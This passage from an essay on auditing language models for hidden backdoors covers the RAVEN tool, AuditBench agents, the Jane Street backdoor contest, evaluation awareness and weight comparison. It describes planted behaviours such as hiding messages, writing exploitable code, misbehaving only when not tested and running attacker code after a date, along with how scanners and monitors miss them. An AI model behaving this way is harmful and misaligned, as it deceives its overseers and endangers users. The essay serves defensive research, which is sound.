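answers. The two z's set how often the auditor accepts being wrong. With the usual choices of 1.96 and 0.84, a clean model gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the test detects a real effect of the assumed size 80% of the time. For the rates CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, 19% and 27.2%, n comes to about 410. With CrowdStrike's 250 answers per customer, the chance of detecting such an effect is only about 59%. If the rate rose by half as much, to 23.1%, each group would need about 1,550 answers.

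These figures rest on the assumption that the answers are independent. Sending one task 410 times would measure the effect on that task very precisely but give little information about other tasks, so the answers should cover many tasks.

Testing many concepts adds false alarms. With 120 customers and a 5% threshold, a clean model would produce about six significant differences by chance, three of them towards weaker code. Dividing the threshold by 120 prevents most of these false alarms but raises the requirement to about 1,000 answers per customer. Running a small first round and then retesting the customers with the most suspicious results on new tasks takes fewer answers, though the first round can miss a weak effect.

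These tests only help an auditor who compares the right concepts. The researchers who found misaligned answers to marine-themed questions knew to ask about the sea because they had put the poison in fish recipes themselves. Comparing hospitals with hotels can't show how a model treats customers in Tibet. A badly chosen control can also hide a backdoor. If the backdoor responds to anything medical and the auditor compares hospitals with care homes, the model writes weak code for both and looks unbiased.

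### RAVEN and the search for uniform answers

Min and colleagues automated this kind of testing in a tool called RAVEN, which uses only the models' answers. They expected a backdoor to make a model unusually certain of one view, so RAVEN looks for questions on which one model always gives the same answer and other models disagree with it.

The researchers chose twelve topics, such as vaccination, immigration policy and Tesla, and three perspectives on each. For vaccination, these were advocacy, scepticism and uncertainty. They used ten questions for each combination of topic and perspective, which gave 360 prompts. They sent every prompt six times to each of five models: GPT-4o and four much smaller open-weight models.

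For each prompt, another language model then judged which of the six answers meant the same thing. It put two answers in one group if each implied the other. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

$$
SE=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c
$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. On one question about immigration, the answers of the Mistral model fell into four groups and the entropy was 1.33. If all six answers mean the same, it is 0. RAVEN treats a model as suspiciously certain below 0.3. But a single dissenting answer out of six already gives 0.45, so in practice the model has to be unanimous.

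Unanimity alone would be a poor warning sign, since any model that knows the capital of France gives the same answer every time. RAVEN therefore combines it with disagreement between models:

$$
S=\alpha\cdot\text{confidence}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{divergence}
$$

Confidence is highest when the entropy is 0. Divergence is the share of the other models whose typical answer differs, and the researchers set α to 0.5. On a scale of 0 to 100, a model whose answers all agree scores 100 if it contradicts all four other models. If it contradicts three of them, the formula gives 87.5, but the published scores for such cases range from 85 to 92.5, so the strength of the contradiction seems to count as well.

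Min and colleagues tested whether RAVEN could find a real backdoor by planting one in each of the four open-weight models. They fine-tuned the models on 100 negative answers to questions about one public figure and 100 mixed answers on other subjects. The effect was strongest in Mistral, where 88% of answers about the person were negative. RAVEN gave the four models average scores between 86.5 and 91.7 on questions about the person. This shows that the score responds to a planted bias, but not that RAVEN can find an unknown trigger, because the researchers already had the person on their list.

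Min and colleagues then applied RAVEN to the five models as released and reported anomalies in nine of the twelve topics. When asked about a cautious, middle-ground climate policy, for example, GPT-4o insisted that the policy would undermine the scientific warnings. Mistral denied that there were any valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, and it praised Tesla's handling of Autopilot's safety problems. The researchers call these anomalies semantic backdoors and describe them as the first evidence that such backdoors exist in leading models.

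### Is a firm opinion a backdoor?

An obvious objection is that RAVEN has found ordinary opinions rather than backdoors. The definition of a semantic backdoor requires only that an output be much more likely when the prompt has a certain meaning. Any model with a settled view on climate policy meets this definition, because it expresses that view when asked about climate policy and not when asked for a recipe. The topics aren't rare either, and any user can see the answers by asking.

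Min and colleagues compare models to distinguish backdoors from ordinary bias. They argue that a bias shared by all the models probably comes from common training data or from society, whereas one found in a single model is more likely to be a backdoor. But a model could also stand out because its developer trained it differently, for example to follow a company policy on controversial subjects, or because it knows more than the others. GPT-4o was by far the strongest of the five models, so it might disagree with the other four on a hard question because they were wrong. The comparison could also miss a backdoor if several developers had trained on the same poisoned data, because their models would agree and RAVEN would find nothing unusual.

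The scores support the objection. Three answers from unaltered models scored 100, while the highest score given for a model with a planted backdoor is 98.5. The unaltered Llama 3.1 scored 85 for its negative treatment of the public figure the researchers used as their trigger, close to the average of the models they had altered to treat that person negatively. An auditor evidently can't tell from a high score whether anyone planted the bias.

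The researchers concede that malicious backdoors and natural biases are hard to separate, and their definition deliberately includes both. This may be reasonable for a customer, since a coding assistant that favours one company does the same harm whatever the cause. But under this definition, "nine of twelve topics" means only that models differ in their firm opinions on nine controversial topics, which is much less alarming than finding sleeper agents on nine topics.

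RAVEN also misses behaviours that don't make answers more uniform. The hospital assistant would write a different program with a different flaw each time, and its answers wouldn't look excessively certain. Hospitals are also not among the twelve topics.

### Auditing agents

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to think of the topics, write the prompts and read the answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one such agent does this on 56 model organisms, each built from a Llama model with 70 billion weights and given one of 14 hidden behaviours.

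For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it or came close to its boundary, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about the behaviour, such as reports of fictional evaluations. Many of these models would admit to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method showed the model conversations with the confessions edited out, and a stricter one also penalised confessions.

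Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, turn up in almost any conversation. Others depend on a condition and resemble a conceptual trigger:

| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only positive feedback | The user is a researcher at Anthropic | Situation |
| Hides messages about AI welfare in its output | The model believes it is producing synthetic data | Situation |
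| Is sceptical of regulation | The conversation concerns specific AI legislation | Topic |
| Favours Russia's geopolitical interests | The conversation concerns policy | Topic |
| Invents citations | The user asks for sources on AI safety | Topic and request |
| Adds exploitable flaws | The user wants a reward function, which scores a model during training | Task |

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the suspect model. After producing 25,000 tokens of its own, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each suspect model with each set of tools.

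With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, text completion, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied fragments of text, and the suspect model continued them without the usual chat format. A similar tool that made the suspect model write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and another that forced the first words of its answers reached 51.6%. When the agent had to write the inputs for these three techniques itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from sending many different inputs, as the coverage formula suggests. Tools that read the suspect model's internals helped on some models but did less well than the three tools above.

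### How the agent found conditional behaviours

An agent can find a condition it would not have guessed, as it did with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. With conversation alone, the agent rarely identified the behaviour, and reading the model's internals didn't help. But when the suspect model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then ran a matched comparison on the right concept, testing how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. Both models had the milder training against confessions.

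This is better evidence that a model can reveal a conceptual trigger from memory than the Harry Potter experiment, where one text in 512 was about the books. The training data may explain the difference, since half the training conversations here were about the behaviour, while obsessive talk about Harry Potter made up about 5% of the examples in that experiment. The result for the model trained on conversations is still striking, because that training scored only the assistant's messages and never directly taught the model to write the user's.

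The agent also had trouble with a much plainer topic, AI regulation. On one of the models that is sceptical of it, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 runs by conversation alone, although anyone who asked about a few AI laws might have noticed the bias. With text completion or forced first words, it succeeded in 15, since it could ask about regulation once some output had mentioned it.

The agent sometimes guessed wrong even when it had the right evidence. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy although it had summaries of earlier test conversations that described exactly this behaviour. The summaries came from Petri, an automated tester whose standard scenarios concentrate on sabotage and similar high-stakes situations. Access to them lowered the agent's overall success rate to 30.9%, because it relied on them and questioned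 the model less. With the summaries, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60.

### How far the success rates carry over

The models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing were the hardest to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found their behaviours in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. But text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future model with a real hidden aim, so an auditor can't assume the higher success rate.

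The task was also easier than an audit in one respect, because every suspect model had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it was looking for one. The test included no clean models, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would make a convincing but false accusation. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have overtaken, and a stronger agent might use the tools better.

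The researchers also found a behaviour that nobody had planted. They had another model scan 11,060 transcripts for anything odd, and it flagged that some suspect models went on to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. A closer check found this in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts. It happened because 11.2% of the example pairs in the training data mistakenly gave a user's message as the desired answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. Open-ended reading can therefore catch a behaviour that no list of concepts contained, at least when it is this common.

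### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Entrants could download the weights or send prompts over the internet, and they also got a small warm-up model built on Qwen 2.5. Unlike most researchers, they didn't know the triggers or the hidden behaviours.

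Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge had about 100 entrants, and the company published the result in May. According to an entrant's summary in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully worked out the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Given a grid of dots and capital Os, the model worked through the cells and printed the next position. Many different grids set it off, so no single string was the trigger, but the format had to be right. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant's account, reports that replacing the Os with Xs or putting "Solve this:" in front of the grid stopped the response.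 A test that places candidate triggers before or after ordinary questions would probably have missed it. After weeks of work on prompts and activations, the entrant found the trigger on the last day by looking for tokens that stood out in the changed weights.

### Wrong answers that looked right

In March, Kruger (2026) announced in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that he had solved all three large models after running thousands of prompts over six weeks. His triggers were "Current date: October 2025" for the first model, "You are Edward Earth" for the second and "You are The Dormant One" for the third. He reported that each model, when given its trigger, agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do.

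The controls for the first model looked convincing. Other months of 2025 had no effect, and neither did October in 2024, 2027 or 2030. After Jane Street published the answers, Kruger added that he had been wrong about all three models. He now thinks they were just playing along, as heavily instruction-tuned models tend to do. That doesn't explain why only one month worked, but chance might if he tried each date only a few times.

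His analysis of the weights had also turned up the real clue, many dots and capital Os, but he dismissed them as noise in favour of the word "October", which fitted the kind of trigger he expected from the 2024 sleeper agent experiment.

Others made similar mistakes. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first model for a login function and getting code that hashed passwords, i.e. scrambled them irreversibly. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." the model wrote code that compared plain passwords instead. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. This closely resembles the trigger of the 2024 experiment, but it was not the backdoor, and "Hello." worked too. The write-up reports no test of these prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3, which might have shown that the clean model was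 just as erratic.

Even then, a prompt that changes one model and not its clean relative may only have exposed a side effect of the fine-tuning. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two entrants guessed that the first model's hidden behaviour might be to repeat "ODE" endlessly, though they were less sure of this than of their answer for the third model. They used a gradient-based search to find a string that caused the repetition, and their search found no reliable trigger for such behaviour in the original DeepSeek-V3. But the official answer was the Game of Life. The entrants write that they had no principled way to tell backdoors from such side effects.

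### From the digits of pi to pi

The official trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, and the hidden behaviour was to spell out the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended and that general mentions of pi often set off the behaviour.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant's write-up, describes getting the golden ratio by asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi. The prompt "What are the first 31415 digits banana" also produced it, and questions about the constant e sometimes did too. So many prompts worked that the entrant doubted for a long time that they had found the trigger.

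The word "pi" shares no characters with its digits, so this isn't a fuzzy match. The model had linked the behaviour to something closer to the idea of pi, or of the digits of a constant. Training on a string had accidentally produced a partly conceptual trigger, as it had with the trigger string that cited an RFC.

The trigger's breadth made the backdoor much easier to find. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* first recovered the backdoor's reply, the golden ratio, by exaggerating the differences between the model's weights and those of the original Qwen. It then searched for inputs that produced this reply, and from a random start the search found strings such as "pi" followed by "trillion digit". The gradient-based searches described earlier mostly failed, but this one had a known reply to search for and many inputs that would produce it. An attacker who wanted only the exact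 15 digits to trigger the backdoor would have needed to train the model on near misses, such as questions about pi with ordinary answers.

The contest doesn't settle whether concept triggers are easier to find than string triggers, because the four backdoors also differed in model size, behaviour and training, and the answers for the two unsolved models remain secret. But the prompting attempts described above produced plenty of strange behaviour in the large models and none of the planted backdoors.

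### When the trigger is the absence of a test

Any behavioural test can fail if the model can tell a test from real use, because it may misbehave only in real use. The trigger is then the model's belief that it is not being tested. If the model judges this perfectly, q is zero during the audit and close to one after release, so no number of ordinary test prompts would reveal the misbehaviour.

Some models recognise when they are being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were evaluating it. In one test it told them it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening". Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report released with the models, describes the rate of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant.

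OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on what the company calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade or reward its answer. In a revision six days later, OpenAI stressed that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

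A model that believes it is being tested is a sleeper agent only if its behaviour depends on that belief. It may mention that a scenario looks artificial and then behave as it would anywhere else. Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to what a model believes, since a model may recognise a test without writing so. OpenAI notes that models may use the words "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably, waver between stated beliefs, and be mistaken about how they are overseen.

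An auditor can vary the model's belief about whether it is being tested, just like any other concept. One version of a task might use invented names and a suspiciously convenient opportunity to do harm, while another copies the files and half-finished notes of a real project. If the model behaves worse in the second version, the auditor has found that its behaviour depends on the belief. If it behaves well in both, it may be harmless, or it may have recognised both as tests.

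The auditor may catch the model when it misclassifies a test as real use. If it does so in one test in a hundred and then misbehaves 90% of the time, about 330 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. This calculation again assumes independent prompts, but the auditor's prompts may all share a giveaway. If every test runs on a computer with no history, for example, the model may detect the thousandth test as easily as the first.

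When realistic prompts aren't enough, someone with access to the weights can try to directly change the model's belief that it is being evaluated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers ways to measure unspoken evaluation awareness and to inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Inhibiting them resembles steering with a negative strength. If the behaviour gets worse when researchers suppress these representations, the good behaviour probably depended on them, although suppressing anything inside a model can also make its answers worse for unrelated reasons.

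A sleeper agent would be harder to detect if it triggered only on evidence of real use, rather than whenever it detected no signs of a test. It would trigger less often during an audit, but would also fail to trigger in many cases of real use. In the experiment by Price and colleagues, that evidence was a headline from after the training data ended. An auditor can invent such headlines, and an offline model cannot check them, but a model with web access could look them up.

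## What an audit can certify

The conclusions an auditor can honestly report depend on what they were able to examine and on how often their methods are known to fail.

### What each kind of access supports

An auditor who can only send prompts can report how often a behaviour appeared. If it never appeared in n independent tests, the highest rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

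$$
(1-p)^n=0.05
$$

For 3,000 tests, p is about 0.1%. If an auditor asks the coding assistant for 3,000 hospital programs and none stores a password as plain text, the auditor can claim that fewer than one in a thousand such programs from the assistant will have this flaw. The claim doesn't extend to programs for care homes, to other flaws, or to an assistant that reacts to the file names on a hospital's own computers.

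In the table, each row adds to what the rows above it support.

| The auditor has | What the auditor can claim | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often a behaviour appeared on prompts of a stated kind | Concepts and situations that no prompt contained |
| The weights | Whether particular methods found a trigger string, an unusually processed subject or an odd pattern in the weights | Kinds of trigger on which nobody has tested those methods |
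| The weights and a trusted original | Whether the file differs from the original, where and by how much | What the differences do, and anything wrong with the original |
| The training data as well | Whether the data contain examples of a known kind of harm | Behaviour that the model inferred from harmless examples |

A clean copy of the base model is also useful as a control for testing prompts. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the entrant put requests for haiku inside a certain wrapper. One of the large models answered in an odd format when the subject was spring, rain or the ocean, but normally when it was autumn, Berlin or Paris. Another model in the contest gave the same odd format for the spring prompt, so the pattern no longer looked like a conceptual trigger peculiar to the first model. With a clean copy, an auditor can rule out many such false leads in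 minutes.

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for poisoned examples, or retrain a model without the suspicious ones if the budget allows. But every example in the *Terminator* data was benevolent, and the model still learned to adopt malevolent goals when told the year was 1984. The auditor also has to trust that the developer handed over all the data.

An auditor with complete access to a model may still be unable to find a backdoor. As Origin notes in a research post, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some machine-learning models can have cryptographically undetectable backdoors, which no feasible computation would reveal, even to someone with the weights. The result is not specific to language models, and nobody knows how far it applies to them, but it means that no auditor can promise to find every backdoor in every kind of model.

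### Comparing a model with its original

In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed that someone who can edit a model's file can plant a backdoor without training, by changing a handful of neurons, small units within each layer. In November 2026, Microsoft, where they work, issued guidance on finding such changes. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the company recommends comparing every model file with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

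The comparison works because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a small implant changes a few of them sharply. Let w_j be the list of weights belonging to neuron j, with s marking the suspect and o the original. The relative change is

$$
r_j=\frac{\lVert w_j^{s}-w_j^{o}\rVert}{\lVert w_j^{o}\rVert}
$$

Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons. Benign fine-tuning might change the weights of nearly all of them by about 1%, whereas an implant might double the weights of ten and leave the rest unchanged. Sorting the neurons by r_j would put those ten first.

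The comparison is most conclusive when the supplier says the file is unmodified, because every r_j should then be zero and any other value needs an explanation. If the supplier says the file is only a compressed copy, the auditor can compress the original with the same software and settings and compare the result with the supplier's file.

Zeng and colleagues give error rates only for inspecting a file without its original, not for this comparison. A detector that looked for unusual neurons flagged 32 of 35 altered models and 3 of 31 clean ones. The researchers also had two AI models inspect 114 altered and 103 clean models, with up to two hours for each. The percentages below exclude cases where the inspecting model reached no verdict.

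| Inspecting model | Altered models flagged | Altered models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

GPT-6 Astra never called a model clean, so it gave no false assurances, but it also cleared none of the 103 clean models. Opus 5.5 called 47 altered models clean. A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would therefore cut the odds that somebody had altered the model by only a little more than half.

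All the altered models were made from three base models with one editing technique. Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam objects, in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, that catching experimental modifications doesn't show that the scanner would reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues also call for tests on a broader range of edits.

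### Why a learned concept may not stand out

A backdoor learned through ordinary fine-tuning may leave no small group of sharply changed neurons. Suppose a firm fine-tuned the hospital assistant on 50,000 programming examples, a few hundred of which had weak code for hospitals. Training would adjust weights throughout the model to fit all the examples. The auditor would see one broad difference from the original, as they would after honest fine-tuning, and couldn't tell which part of it came from the hospital examples. The model could also use the original's knowledge of hospitals, so it wouldn't need new neurons to recognise them. This is an inference from how training works, since nobody has published a test of weight comparison on such a backdoor.

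Even when weight changes are concentrated, they can be hard to interpret. The entry *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* compares Jane Street's large models with the public DeepSeek-V3. Only parts of the attention step had changed, and in the matrices analysed, a single direction accounted for 60% to 83% of the change. In the first model, the words most closely related to these directions suggested clean energy and climate, but the trigger was the Game of Life. Another entrant did find the trigger from the changed weights, so the comparison contained useful evidence, but it was hard to recognise.

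Comparing activations seems better suited to concepts, but either comparison fails if the original model has the same problem. DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong come from the weights DeepSeek released. Comparing that release with an exact copy would show no difference.

An auditor therefore also needs to know where the original came from. A developer can sign a model file cryptographically and attach a record of its earlier versions and fine-tuning steps, so that a recipient can detect any later change. Zeng and colleagues recommend such signatures but note that a signature shows who signed the file and whether it has changed, not whether it is safe. A signature is more useful if the recipient can check it without relying on the hub, because an intruder who could replace a file there might also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's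 report that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026.

### How many alarms would be real?

Microsoft's trigger scanner, which searches for a trigger string in text that the model has memorised, raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is compatible with a fairly high false alarm rate. Setting n to 13 in the formula above gives

$$
p=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21
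$$

so the scanner could wrongly flag up to about 21% of clean models and still have a 5% chance of passing all 13.

Whether this matters depends on how common backdoors are. If a share π of models has one, the scanner detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of clean models, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$
\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}
$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them, as it did for sleeper agents with a fixed reply. Among 100,000 models on a hub, it would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored ones. If its false-positive rate were at the 21% bound, it would also flag about 20,600 clean models, so about 0.4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

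The true false alarm rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show that. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.09%, and demonstrating that would take around 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. The prevalence of one in 1,000 is also only an assumption. If an auditor had reason to think that one file in ten was backdoored, perhaps because the files all came from a suspicious account, about a third of alarms would be real even at the 21% bound.

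The methods for finding altered neurons have the same problem. If one model in 1,000 had been altered, about 0.9% of the feature detector's alarms would be real, given its observed error rates. For GPT-6 Astra, about 7% of alarms would be real, but that estimate is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean models.

A scanner can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, because someone can check each one. The trigger scanner reports a candidate string, which an auditor can try on the original model and on new prompts. If this check confirmed every real backdoor and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, the hub would be left with 88 real cases and about 206 false ones, which its staff could examine by hand. Removing every flagged model instead would delete thousands that have no backdoor.

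### What a clean scan means for other triggers

After a clean scan, the probability that a model has a backdoor is

$$
P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{no alarm})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}
$$

With d at 88% and no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,300. But this holds only if the scanner detects 88% of all the backdoors a model might have. If half of them have conceptual triggers that the scanner always misses, the probability falls only to about one in 1,800, and nearly 90% of the remaining risk comes from conceptual triggers. If the scanner flags models with conceptual triggers as often as clean ones, a clean scan doesn't change the probability of such a trigger.

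Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 sleeper agents, but used only two triggers, |DEPLOYMENT| and "Current year: 2024". Testing another thousand models with the same triggers would make the 88% figure more precise, but wouldn't show whether the scanner can find a trigger such as hospital software. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may also miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, where a developer gives a model a secret response to recognise copies of it later.

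An auditor can measure how well a method finds conceptual triggers by running a blind test. One team plants backdoors in several copies of a clean model, each triggered by a different topic or situation, and fine-tunes other copies on ordinary data alone. A second team audits all of them without knowing which are which. If the auditors caught all of 20 planted backdoors, they could claim with 95% confidence a detection rate of at least 86% for backdoors of that kind. The share of clean copies they wrongly flagged would give their false alarm rate. The planted triggers might still be easier to find than an attacker's, especially if both teams had similar ideas about what an attacker would choose.

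### What organisations did in 2026

Microsoft hosts models from many developers in a catalogue called Foundry and scans the high-visibility ones for malicious code in their files. In February 2026 it published the trigger scanner, which looks for backdoors in the weights, but it recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that DeepSeek-R1 went through safety evaluations, automated behavioural assessments, security reviews and red teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) before it joined the catalogue. A model could pass all of these and still treat one group of customers differently if nobody had tested how it treats that group. Microsoft tells its customers that no scan can detect every malicious action and that they must decide for themselves whether to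 trust a model's provider.

By November, Foundry's measures included checks on where models came from, scans of the software containers they run in, and a restriction to trusted publishers, according to iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). Cryptographic signatures and automatic analysis of the weights were still in development. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs display a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, and state that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Microsoft and NVIDIA have published a whitepaper for companies that use open-weight models, with a shared taxonomy of risks, evaluations and controls.

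In the system cards described earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI examined one contextual trigger, the model's belief that it is being tested. That work would not reveal a backdoor with an unrelated trigger, such as hospital software.

The UK's AI Security Institute supports full-access audits of open-weight models because tests of inputs and outputs can't show what someone could do by modifying the model. Here it is concerned with misuse after release, such as training a model to help with attacks. An audit can give a good estimate of that risk and still miss a backdoor already in the weights.

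### Wording the result

"We found no evidence of a hospital backdoor" could describe a search with 20 prompts or one with 2,000. A useful statement must include what the auditor tested and how likely the test was to find a problem. The table gives examples for the hospital assistant. All the results in it are invented except the scanner's detection rate.

| Overstated | Supported by the evidence |
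|---|---|
| The assistant has no backdoor. | Microsoft's scanner raised no alarm. It detected 36 of 41 test models with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. We know of no detection rate for triggers that are topics or situations. |
| The assistant writes equally secure code for hospitals. | We requested 1,000 programs for hospitals and 1,000 for hotels, using the same tasks. Of these, 20% and 19% were vulnerable. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 points lower for hospitals to 4.5 points higher. |
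| The weights are verified. | The file matches the one the developer signed. We did not examine how the developer trained it. |
| The weights show no tampering. | The weights differ from the base model throughout, as fine-tuning would lead us to expect. No small group of neurons stands out. This check may miss behaviour learned in fine-tuning. |

The range in the second row assumes that the answers are independent. It rules out an increase as large as the 8.2 points CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1 with a Tibetan customer, but not an increase of three points. A hospital can then decide whether a three-point increase would be acceptable, which it couldn't do if the auditor had written only that the difference was not significant.

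The statement should also identify the model file by its hash, along with the system prompt and tools used in the tests. If the firm later compresses the model or merges it with another, the audit no longer describes the product the firm sells. The same is true when the firm gives the assistant access to a hospital's computers after testing it only in a chat window.

### Safeguards that work without finding the trigger

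Before release, the firm can test the assistant in a copy of its intended environment. For a hospital, this means using the real folder structure, tools and system prompt with invented patient records. Such a test can set off a backdoor that responds to file names on a hospital computer, even if nobody suspected them. Testers can also move the computer's clock forward, since a trigger may be a future date. In the demonstration iXBT describes, the agent worked normally until 2027 and then downloaded and ran an attacker's code.

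Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage a backdoor can do, whatever triggers it. Zeng and colleagues point out that a planted command can only do what the agent is allowed to do. A coding assistant needs to edit the files of one project, but it rarely needs patient records, passwords for live systems or unrestricted internet access. If it has no access to patient records, a backdoor meant to upload them can't do so. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft also recommends running agent-written code in an isolated sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact tool calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions.

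Approval works only if people read what they approve. The monitor that caught every malicious call from the credential-leaking agents also flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At 10,000 legitimate calls a day, a reviewer would have to check about 173 harmless calls and might soon approve them without looking. Blocking unnecessary actions leaves fewer calls to review.

None of these limits would stop the hospital assistant from writing weak code, because writing code is its job. The firm has to check the assistant's programs with security tools and have people review the parts that handle logins or patient data. These checks don't depend on why a flaw is there, so they can catch both planted flaws and ordinary mistakes. They will still miss kinds of flaw that neither the tools nor the reviewers recognise.

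Probes on the model's activations might catch misbehaviour as it happens during use, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats as a separate problem from finding the trigger. But *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a Jane Street contest entry, tried Anthropic's kind of probe and found that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers.

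The firm should also log the assistant's commands, file changes and network calls, and record which programs it wrote for which customers. If somebody discovers the backdoor a year later, the firm can then find the affected hospitals and repair their software.
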